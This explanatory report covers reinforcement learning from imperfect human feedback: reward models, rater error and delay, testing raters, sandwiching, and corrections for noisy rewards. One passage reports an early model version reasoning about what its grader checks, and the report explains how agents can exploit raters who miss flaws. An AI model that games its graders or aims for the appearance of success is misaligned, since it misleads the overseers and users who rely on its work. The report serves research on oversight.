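# Learning from noisy, delayed and poorly informed human feedback

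## How an agent learns from ratings, and what can be wrong with them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its work. The system produces an answer, a program or a movement. A person scores the result or picks the better of two attempts, and training then makes the system more likely to repeat the behaviour people judged better. Developers use RLHF when nobody can write down a formula for success. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two chatbots in response to the same request. Unlike a question about who is president, the question of which poem is better has no right answer, so developers have to ask people.

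In this report, the *agent* is the AI system in training. The *rater* is the person whose judgement becomes the agent's reward, or a model that stands in for that person. *True quality* is how good the rater would judge the work to be, by her own interests, if she knew everything relevant. A rating is evidence about true quality, but its reliability varies.

### From a rating to a reward

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into three steps, which developers usually repeat in rounds.

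The agent starts with a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. It acts, and the rater responds to a sample of what it did. Casper and colleagues write the response as y = f(H, x, ε), where H is the human, x the sample of work and ε random noise. Because of ε, the same person can respond differently to the same work on two occasions, even in this idealised description.

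Next the developer fits a *reward model*, a second network that takes a piece of work as input and predicts its rating. The developer fits this network by adjusting it until its predictions are as close as possible to the ratings people gave. The reward model is needed because an agent makes far more attempts than people can rate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that an agent can need weeks of real-time play to learn one Atari game, and no person could comment on every move. A few thousand human ratings can train a reward model, which then rates millions of attempts.

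In the last step, the developer adjusts the agent to raise its average predicted rating, usually minus a penalty for drifting far from its original behaviour. Actions with high predicted ratings become more probable, and other actions become less probable.

The form of the feedback affects what the reward model can learn. White, Wu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a comparison between two attempts carries a single bit of information, and the rater cannot report that both attempts were bad. They had raters sort single clips of behaviour into classes instead, for instance from "very bad" to "very good". Their method sets the boundaries between classes so that the model puts as many clips in each class as the rater did, which lets it learn from both harsh and lenient raters. Ratings gave better results than comparisons on one simulated walking task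 with five or six classes, and on another with two or three, where adding more classes made the results worse. The raters in those runs were programs that scored clips using the task's real reward, so the runs tested the format of feedback and hardly tested the effect of mistaken raters.

### Human ratings beside automatic checks and AI judges

The idea that people's choices reveal their goals comes from economics, where it is called revealed preference theory. Researchers brought it into reinforcement learning in the 2000s. In Knox and Stone's 2009 TAMER framework, for example, a person encouraged or discouraged an agent's individual actions. According to Casper and colleagues, a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues popularised learning from human feedback in its present form, and by 2023 this was the main way of finetuning large language models such as GPT-4 and Claude before release.

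In 2026 human ratings are one source of reward among several. Where a program can verify the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers often skip the rater and reward correct answers directly. For open-ended work, many now use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model marks as met or not (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which applies rubrics to feedback on essays, computes the reward as the weighted share of criteria met. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and an answer meets the first and the last, the reward is 4/6, or about 0.67. Criteria that describe faults can have negative weights, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the resulting number as a proxy for quality, as a human score would be.

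Developers also mix these sources. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores, an overall score and code-based checks into one reward. The code checks only surface features such as length, formatting and keywords, so a judge still has to assess everything else.

People still take part, both as raters and as the source of preferences that train or select an AI judge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, states that the company engages workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and Anthropic repeated the statement in July for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning among the training text. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) rewards a judge when its scores for two separate answers match the order people preferred.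 *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses preference labels more sparingly, to select training examples whose scores agree with them. It also gives its judge tools to check the work as well as read it.

A judge with tools can catch errors that a hurried person would miss, but the agent still learns from the judge's verdict on the work.

### Training favours the expected rating

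Suppose an agent meets the same kind of situation thousands of times and tries two different actions in it. The ratings for each action scatter, and training responds to their average. The action that training favours is therefore the one with the highest value of

E[rating | situation, action],

the *expected rating*: the average rating that the action would receive, given what the agent knows when it acts. The rater would like training to favour the action with the highest value of

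E[true quality | situation, action].

The procedure never computes this second quantity, so an agent can exploit what Casper and colleagues call "the difference between what is good and what is evaluated positively".

Because the agent is penalised for drifting away from its earlier behaviour, lower-rated actions become rarer but may not disappear. When a reward model supplies the rewards, training pushes the agent towards actions with high *predicted* ratings, so mistakes in the predictions add to the raters' mistakes. Lambert therefore calls reward models proxy objectives.

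All this can happen without the agent having any notion of a rater, because training makes actions that scored well more likely. But language models do sometimes reason explicitly about their graders. In one training task, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 had to add a post to a business's social-media scheduler. Nobody had told it that the result would be graded, but its written reasoning went through what "the grader probably checks", including whether the body of the post was free of hashtags. Anthropic found such cases concerning because they imply that the model, at that stage, put appearing to succeed ahead of succeeding. Anthropic saw no clear instances of similar overt reasoning in the finished model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its results than earlier models had. The example is therefore evidence that training can produce a model that explicitly aims for a high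 rating, but only weak evidence about how a released model behaves.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two quantities can differ. A shop owner who cannot read code asks an agent to build her an ordering system, and the agent can build it in one of two ways.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| How it looks to her | Polished | Plainer |
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
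| Chance of failure within three months | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The *immediate rating* is the one she gives on delivery, before she has seen any consequences. If these ratings are the reward, A earns half a point more than B on average, and the agent learns to build A. Knowing the two chances of failure exactly wouldn't change this, because they don't help the agent predict the score she gives on delivery. Asking a thousand similar shop owners wouldn't help either, because their average ratings would only get closer to 4.5 for A and 4.0 for B.

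Is A really the worse system? That depends on what a failure costs her. Suppose her first impressions are right about everything except the risk, and call the cost of a failure L, measured in points on her own scale. Then A is worth 4.5 − 0.30L to her and B is worth 4.0 − 0.05L, which makes B better whenever L is greater than 2. If a broken ordering system means a week without sales, most owners would put the cost well above that. (A *later rating*, which she gives after some of the consequences have shown, can reverse the order.)

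### Three defects in a rating

The shop owner's rating suffers from more than one problem at once, and the problems call for different remedies.

*Random error* is the mildest problem with ratings. A diner in a hurry taps three stars when she meant four, and another accidentally taps five. The expected rating of an action is its expected true quality plus the average error for that action. If the average error is the same for every action, it doesn't change how the actions rank. This is true when slips cancel out, and also when a rater is half a point too harsh on everything. However, random error means the agent needs more ratings before the averages become clear.

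Hurried raters can also make more harmful errors. Companies often pay raters per example, and Casper and colleagues note that this gives raters an incentive to cut corners. Different raters may take the same shortcuts. If tired raters all prefer the answer that sounds more confident, the average error is larger for confident answers than for hesitant ones. Error that favours some kinds of work over others is called *systematic error*, and an agent can exploit it.

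*Delay* is a problem when someone rates work before its results are known. Suppose a homeowner rates a roofer in August, on the afternoon the work is finished, and the first heavy rain comes in November. Her rating may be careful and honest, but she hired the roofer to keep the rain out, and she won't know whether the roof does that until the rain comes.

The remaining defect is that the rater may *lack the knowledge to judge*. A dental patient can tell whether the drilling hurt and whether the dentist was kind, but not whether the tooth needed a filling. Unlike the homeowner, he may never find out, because a tooth that didn't need a filling will feel fine for years afterwards.

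Sometimes raters lack information that somebody could have shown them. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat pictures, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked the same on the screen as reaching for it. A better camera angle would presumably have helped. In other cases raters have all the information and still can't use it. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking a model's summaries of passages missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

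The shop owner's rating has all three defects. She might tap a 4 when she meant a 5, the failure may not appear for up to three months, and she couldn't find its cause in the code even if the agent showed her the faulty line. Asking more owners reduces the effect of mistaken taps. Some of the other problems can be addressed by waiting three months before asking for a rating, though she might still miss a fault that silently loses one order in fifty.

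### Why a rater who knows less can still teach

A rater can be less skilled than the agent and still give useful feedback. People who can't cook, for example, give informative ratings of restaurants. Leike and colleagues base their approach on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. A spectator at a game of Go can see who won without knowing which moves were responsible. The agent has to work that out, which researchers call the credit assignment problem, and reinforcement learning is a method for doing so. This also allows an agent to become better than the people who rated it, which is hard if it only copies what they do.

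Leike and colleagues acknowledge that judging a bare yes-or-no answer is about as hard as answering the question. They expect judging to be easier than answering once the rater can also ask for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. The errors that people missed in summaries suggest some caution, since evaluating an explanation may still be too hard for the rater.

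In the ideal case, a rater knows enough if she knows every relevant fact that the agent knows. If she also rates each piece of work at her honest best estimate of its true quality, the agent's expected rating for an action equals the action's expected true quality. The action with the highest expected rating is then also the one with the highest expected quality. This follows from the law of iterated expectations, by which one's best forecast of a better-informed person's best estimate is one's own best estimate.

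The ideal case fails when the agent knows something about its own work that the rater doesn't. For example, the agent might leave out the code that handles two customers buying the last item at the same moment. If the shop owner doesn't know this, even her best estimate of the system's quality won't reflect what the agent knew when it acted.

But ratings can be far from ideal and still be useful. To choose between two actions, the agent only needs the better one to get a higher rating on average. Diners who miss most of a cook's mistakes still notice some, and if they give careless cooks an average of 3.9 and careful ones 4.3, training will favour care. The shop owner's ratings are also useful for the parts of the ordering system that she can try herself. She can see on the first day whether the order screen confuses her customers, so an agent that learns from her ratings should get better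 at order screens.

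## Finding out what raters can judge, and when

The shop owner's ratings give an agent little incentive to improve at anything she can't judge. Before training on them, a developer needs to find out which parts of the agent's work the owner can judge, and how soon.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated *search qualities*, which a buyer can determine by inspecting a good before buying it, from *experience qualities*, which she can't. The style of a dress is a search quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives wine as an example of an experience good, since the buyer learns how good it is by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term *credence goods* for things that a buyer can't reliably judge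 even after using them, such as car repairs.

With a credence good, the outcome can mislead the buyer in either direction. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that new brake shoes work just as well whether or not the old ones were worn out. A driver who judges the garage by his brakes will therefore praise an unnecessary repair. A wisdom tooth can also start to hurt even though it was healthy at the last check-up, and a patient who judges the dentist by his toothache may then blame a good dentist.

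AI systems do work of all these kinds. A short summary of a text that the rater knows well is close to a search good, because she can compare the two before relying on the summary. She may still miss errors, as the people in the study by Saunders and colleagues did. A recommendation to buy a certain washing machine is mostly an experience good, because after a few months the buyer knows whether the machine works well, though not whether another would have been better.

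A safety argument, a document that sets out why something like a chemical plant is safe to run, is a credence good. Suppose the argument puts the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 10,000 per year when the true chance is 1 in 100. The plant would still have a 74% chance (0.99^30) of running for 30 years without an accident, so decades of good outcomes would be weak evidence that the argument was sound.

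Most work has attributes from more than one class, and *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) recommends classifying the attributes of a good instead of the whole good. In the ordering system, the look of the screen is a search attribute and a crash on a busy Saturday is an experience attribute. The silent loss of one order in fifty is a credence attribute for the shop owner, but a programmer might find it in the code on the first day. The class depends on who is judging, so the developer has to test the actual raters on the actual kind of work.

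### How to test raters

The developer starts with work whose quality is already clear because experts have checked it slowly, a program has checked it, or its results are in. Some of these quality judgments will be wrong. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues cite a study in which researchers and their hired raters agreed only 46% of the time on a summarisation task. But the researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time on a small subset of the tasks, so rater error may not explain all of the disagreement.

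Sometimes no single expert knows the right answer, but specialists can rule out wrong ones. A cardiologist may not know what is causing a patient's symptoms but still be sure it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a model's accuracy from such judgments.

The next step is to plant flaws in some of the work. *Tampered ML* (2026) takes an experimental design from a published machine-learning paper and inserts a realistic flaw. Human reviewers see both versions side by side and choose the sounder one, or answer "Unclear". They then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it was fair and consequential. Without that last check, a rater could be marked down for accepting a harmless flaw.

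Planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) had people read 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into papers, and they found that 34% didn't follow coherently from the neighbouring sentences. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors ranging from subtle to blatant, and almost every AI reviewer it tested caught more of the blatant ones. A catch rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports how blatant the flaws were.

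The test should include omissions too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were pieces of information Litvak had deleted. Real defects that earlier reviews missed are also good test items, since nobody had to invent them.

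The developer should count two kinds of rater error separately. The *false approval rate* is the share of flawed items that raters approve, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of sound items that they reject. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a reviewer that complained about every sentence could have scored 100 out of 100.

Apparent false alarms need checking. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 cases in which an AI judge had objected to an answer that avoided the planted error. None was a false alarm, and 22 of the answers contained a different error.

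The same raters should then judge the same work again after seeing its results, so the developer can estimate how much waiting would help. Raters also improve with practice, so some should rate the work twice without seeing its results, for comparison.

Asking raters for a fresh rating is better than asking whether they want to change their old one, because experts can evidently notice a problem and still leave their rating as it was. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments, but they revised their own ratings about as often when the AI judge was right (17% of the time) as when it was wrong (21%).

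The developer has to repeat the test on the trained agent's output, because training changes what raters see. If training removes the mistakes that raters catch, a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be ones they miss. Training can also raise the false approval rate.

### Sandwiching

A test like this needs somebody who can judge the work better than the raters can. Ajeya Cotra's *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed research that "sandwiches" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge the result. In one of Cotra's examples, people with no medical training would try to get reliable health advice from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and doctors would check how well they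 had done.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version with multiple-choice questions. One group answered questions from specialised exams. Another had five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words, too little time to read it. Participants answered 100 questions alone and another 100 while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes.

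| Share of answers correct | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model together did better than either did alone, though not as well as experts. Each group had only five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each who had done better alone than the model. The participants also saw the right answer after every question, which raters in real training wouldn't.

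The results on confidence matter more for testing raters. On the exam questions, access to the model raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80%, more than it raised their accuracy. When the group's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time. A developer therefore can't ask raters what they are able to judge and rely on their answers.

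A commenter on Cotra's post doubted that sandwiching would lead to a solution, because people have had the same problem for centuries. For example, a business owner who doesn't know the law has to work with a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants. The commenter thought she would usually get a much better contract if she were also a legal expert. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to a similar pairing, in which people who can't check code direct a model that writes software.

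Sandwiching also stops working once no expert is better than the model. Cotra expected that methods that had worked in several fields and for people of different abilities would probably keep working when a model became slightly better than the best experts. That is plausible for a small difference in ability, but the experts could no longer check the results in the same way.

### How accurate raters are

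*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) has some of the most detailed recent figures. In the study, 475 people recruited online judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users. The raters could search the web. Three specially trained fact-checkers voted on each sentence to produce the answer key.

Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict, based on an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. If five raters each had a 75% chance of being right about any sentence and erred independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The actual gain was much smaller, which suggests that many raters misjudged the same sentences, a problem that more raters would not fix.

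An AI rater that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues raised overall accuracy to 89.3% by giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI, and to 91.3% by also showing people the evidence that the AI had found. However, on sentences that the AI got wrong, people who also saw its verdict and reasoning did worse than people who had no help.

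With practice, raters from the same pool reached 82.7% accuracy without help in a later round, and the AI's evidence no longer made them significantly more accurate. A developer who changes the raters' tools or keeps the same raters for months should therefore test them again.

Gemini wrote these sentences in late 2023 and early 2024. A single factual sentence is easier to check than a whole program, so raters could do worse on longer work from today's models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which an Anthropic researcher published in late 2025, is more optimistic about the models of that time. It argues that people could still understand what those models were doing by reviewing it directly, and sometimes needed AI help, but only because there was so much to read.

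But people have to read the work they judge. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code, with fewer review comments per line. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to independent auditors without AI help. Their findings are a reason to test raters under the same workload and deadlines they will have in training, because a rater who finds a fault when there is plenty of time may well miss it with fifty more programs to check that day.

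The developer can use the same test when the rater is a model. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with human experts at spotting flawed solutions to maths problems. The experts agreed that 98.1% of the solutions the model flagged were flawed, but the model caught only 83.2% of the solutions they considered flawed. If the experts were right, the model approved about 17% of flawed solutions.

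### A worked example with 200 items

Suppose a developer plans to train an agent on shop owners' ratings and first tests the owners on 200 ordering systems. (All the numbers are invented.) Programmers have confirmed that 100 of the systems are sound. Another 50 have a fault that shows up in use, such as a wrong total, and the last 50 have a fault hidden in the code. For each system, one owner tries it for twenty minutes and then approves or rejects it.

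If the owners are wrong about a share p of n items, the 95% range for the underlying error rate is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For the sound systems, p is 0.12 and n is 100. The square root is about 0.032, which gives 12% plus or minus 6 points.

| | Wrong verdicts | Error rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound systems rejected | 12 of 100 | 12% | 6–18% |
| Flawed systems approved | 50 of 100 | 50% | 40–60% |
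| – fault visible in use | 8 of 50 | 16% | 6–26% |
| – fault hidden in the code | 42 of 50 | 84% | 74–94% |

The developer needs four times as many items to halve the width of a range. The formula fails when raters make no mistakes, because it gives a range of zero width. A common substitute is an upper limit of 3/n, where n is the number of items, so raters who correctly reject all 50 flawed items could still have a false approval rate as high as 6%.

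The owners were right about 138 of the 200 systems, or 69%, but that figure depends on how many flawed systems the developer put in the test. If only one system in ten were flawed, with the same mix of faults, the same owners would be right 84% of the time, and someone who approved everything without looking would be right 90% of the time. Reporting the two error rates separately would make that person's failure clear, because they would have a false approval rate of 100% and a false rejection rate of 0%.

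To understand the false rejections, the developer should look at the 12 systems that the owners rejected even though they were sound. If those systems have nothing in common, the error may be random, and collecting more ratings per system should help. If most of them have an unfamiliar layout, the error is systematic and the agent will learn to avoid unfamiliar layouts. For visible faults, the developer can use the owners' ratings as they are, since owners reject most of the systems that have such faults.

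Owners approved 84% of the systems with hidden faults and 88% of the sound ones, a difference that could easily be chance. As far as this test can show, their immediate ratings carry almost no information about hidden faults, and asking more owners won't add any.

Waiting might help the owners judge the 50 systems with hidden faults. The developer replays three months of recorded orders through these systems and shows the owners what they would have seen. In 25 of the systems, the fault causes a crash when orders pile up, and in the other 25 it silently loses one order in fifty. The owners had approved 21 of each kind on delivery. After the replay, they approve 2 of the systems that crash and still approve 21 of those that lose orders.

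The developer can therefore use later ratings for crashes. For lost orders, later ratings are no better than immediate ones, so the developer needs a rater who can read code, a program that compares orders sent with orders received, or a training method that works even if the raters never learn the truth.

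## Correcting for random error in ratings

If the shop owners' 12 false rejections were random error, collecting more ratings will help. The number of ratings the developer needs depends on the two error rates the test measured.

### What random error does to a pass rate

Let p be the share of an agent's work that is good, f the false approval rate and m the false rejection rate. Raters approve a share 1 − m of the good work and a share f of the bad work, so the share they approve overall is

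(1 − m)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − f − m)p.

Suppose f is 0.2 and m is 0.3, and the agent has two ways of doing a job, one that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time. Raters will approve 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50 of the work done the better way and 0.45 of the work done the other way. The better method still gets more approvals, but the gap has halved from 10 percentage points to 5. The number of ratings needed to tell two rates apart grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the developer needs about four times as many. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 1,560 ratings of each method instead of 385.

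The factor 1 − f − m, which statisticians call Youden's index or J, is the share of the real gap that remains in the ratings. It is zero when raters approve good and bad work equally often. If f + m is greater than 1, J is negative and the order reverses, so the agent learns the wrong order faster with more ratings. For the hidden faults in the shop owners' test, f was 0.84 and m was 0.12, which makes J 0.04. Even if that small value isn't due to chance, the developer would need 625 times as many ratings as with perfect raters.

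All this assumes that f and m are the same for every kind of work. Systematic error can change the order even when J is well above zero.

### When noise only slows learning

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models how J affects training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm in which the agent answers the same question several times and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. In the model, wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, the agent drifts in no consistent direction. As long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the agent learns but not where it ends up.

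They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba, to write Python programs. They used unit tests to judge whether each program was correct, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| False approval rate | False rejection rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
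| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The effect was in the predicted direction, and a J of −0.1 was enough to destroy nearly all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues stopped every run after 1,410 steps, when the accuracies still differed, so it's unknown whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one. Their theory doesn't predict that the noisy runs would catch up under the usual penalty for drifting from the original behaviour. With that penalty, training settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a weaker signal leaves the model closer to where it started.

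At the same J of 0.3, false approvals did more damage than false rejections, probably because correct programs were rare at the start. Every approved program was correct when the false approval rate was zero, but at a rate of 0.7 the checker approved about 74% of programs, and only about 17% of those were correct. The theory predicts that late in training, when most answers are correct, rejections become more informative than approvals and false rejections slow learning more than false approvals do.

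### Rating the same work more than once

The obvious way to reduce random error is to ask several people. If five raters, each with a false approval rate of f = 0.2 and a false rejection rate of m = 0.3, judge the same item independently and the majority decides, the false approval rate falls to 0.06 and the false rejection rate to 0.16, so J rises from 0.50 to 0.78.

But rating each item five times isn't always the best use of the ratings. To compare the two methods above, the developer would now need about 640 items from each, or 3,200 ratings per method. Rating 1,560 items from each method once would work as well with about half as many ratings. Because an AI agent can usually produce more work easily, spreading the ratings over more items tends to be better. Repeated ratings make sense when work is scarce, when the developer needs the right verdict on a particular item, or when she wants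 to know how reliable each rater is.

A majority vote also helps less when raters make the same mistakes, as Jain and colleagues' raters seem to have done. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, reports that nine leading AI judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Developers can design the rating task so that some shared errors become random. Kaufmann and colleagues list several habits that distort people's answers, such as favouring the first or last option on a list, or giving the same response to every question. Raters also tire, and if they all see the items in the same order, the last items get the least reliable ratings. Shuffling the items for each rater spreads the effect of tiredness evenly across them. Similarly, showing each answer first in half of the comparisons spreads the effect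 of a preference for the first option evenly between the answers.

### Working out which raters are reliable

A majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each rater's error rates without an answer key, which they applied to anaesthetists' judgements of the same patients. For pass/fail ratings it works like this:

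1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each rater's verdicts with the provisional answers to estimate that rater's f and m.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is good, so that reliable raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose one rater has error rates of 0.1 and two others have error rates of 0.4, and good and bad items are equally common. The more accurate rater approves an item and the other two reject it. The approval multiplies the odds that the item is good by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The odds are then 4 to 1, so the item is probably good even though most of the raters rejected it.

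The method treats agreement between raters as a sign of accuracy, which is reasonable only if their errors are independent given the true quality. If nine shop owners and one programmer rate the same ordering systems, and the owners all miss the same hidden faults, the method will rate the programmer as unreliable. Adding some items with known answers, like those in the developer's test, guards against this.

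### Correcting the rewards

A developer who knows the error rates can also adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways of doing so. Their *backward correction* takes the usual reward R, which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, and replaces it with

(R − f) / (1 − f − m).

With f = 0.2 and m = 0.3, an approval earns 1.6 and a rejection earns −0.4. On average, good work then receives 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 and bad work receives 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, which are the rewards a perfect rater would give.

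The correction adds no information, though. It doubles both the gap between approval and rejection and the scatter, so the developer still needs four times as many ratings. If f and m are the same for all the work, it also can't change which of two actions scores higher. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of answers, which would cancel the correction, so Cai and colleagues apply it after that step. The correction is more useful when error rates differ. If a harsh rater judges half of the work and a lenient rater judges the rest, correcting each rater's verdicts by that rater's own error rates puts all the verdicts on the same scale.

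The *forward correction* needs only the false rejection rate, m. It gives approved answers a weight of m and rejected answers a weight of m − 1, or 0.3 and −0.7 in the example. These weights average zero for good answers and −0.5 for bad ones, so training makes bad answers rarer and good ones take their place. The forward correction also avoids dividing by J = 1 − f − m, which makes the backward correction unstable when J is small.

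To estimate m during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck a random sample of the answers that a rule-based maths checker had rejected. Four models trained with the forward correction averaged 1.4 to 2.4 points higher on six sets of maths problems than with the uncorrected checker. For the largest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average rose from 41.1% to 43.1%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached only 29.6% when a language model's judgements replaced the checker's altogether.

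### Allowing for slips in comparisons

Raters who compare two answers make slips too. A reward model gives each answer a score, and the standard formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, turns answer A's lead d over answer B into the probability that a rater picks A:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

If raters pick the wrong answer by accident with probability q, they pick A with probability q + (1 − 2q)P. This is the pass-rate formula with both error rates equal to q.

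Fitting the reward model with this second formula limits the influence of any one surprising choice. Suppose the model gives A a lead of 6, which makes P about 0.998, and a rater picks B. Ordinary fitting pulls A's lead down almost as strongly as it can. With q set at 0.1, the pull is only about 2% as strong, because a slip is a likelier explanation for the choice than a badly wrong score. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues made such an allowance by assuming that raters answered at random 10% of the time. White and colleagues include a similar setting for noisy ratings in their method.

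Correcting for random error also discounts a rater who has noticed something everybody else missed. If a programmer rejects a polished ordering system because of a fault in its code, the correction treats the rejection as a probable mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of comparisons in which the errors depended on features of the work. In some settings, a leading noise-robust method performed badly, and a method with no explicit allowance for noise often did better.

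### Fresh errors and repeated errors

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested how much noise training can tolerate by training Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and flipping test results at random. In one set of runs, each flip reversed the results of all the agent's attempts at a problem together. The average score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0% reached without noise at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. The real losses could be larger, since the 95% range at 20% noise ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

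Noise did more harm when it flipped the results of individual attempts than when it flipped whole groups. Flipping 10% of individual results lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, although that figure comes from only two runs. Plesner and colleagues point out that flipping every result in a group exactly reverses the update. If this happens 10% of the time, the average update is 80% as large and points the same way. Flipping one attempt changes how it compares with all the others in its group, and GRPO's rescaling can then distort the update.

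They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter model and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter model, from one run each. A weak judge can evidently lower the score much more than moderate random flipping does.

In the runs with random flips, the errors were also new each time the agent met a problem, whereas a wrong entry in an answer key rewards the same mistake every time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied wrong answer keys, starting from a set of maths problems whose answers were all supposed to be wrong. In an earlier study, training on this set had seemed to work nearly as well as training on correct answers. But when Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers, 8 were right.

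They removed the correct answers they could find, 16.4% of the set, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. It scored 8.5% to 10% lower than after training on correct answers, and no better than after training that rewarded it only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong. The forward correction didn't help, even when it used the true error rates.

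The wrong answers in this experiment were the model's own earlier mistakes, so it was already likely to give them. Its average reward in training was 149% higher with these answers than with correct ones. Such errors are systematic, so a correction designed for random error can't be expected to remove them. Human mistakes also did harm. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 examples from a set of database queries, and models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate.

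Even when flips are purely random, no single noise rate is safe for every model. According to Gupta and Joshi, one team flipped the rewards for 40% of questions and still trained Qwen2.5-7B to 72% on a standard maths test, compared with 76% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% noise, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that rate (J = 0.4).

### Why random rewards can raise scores

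In a 2025 experiment by Shao and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. The gain from random rewards is unexpected because a reward decided by a coin toss has a J of zero and shouldn't teach an agent anything.

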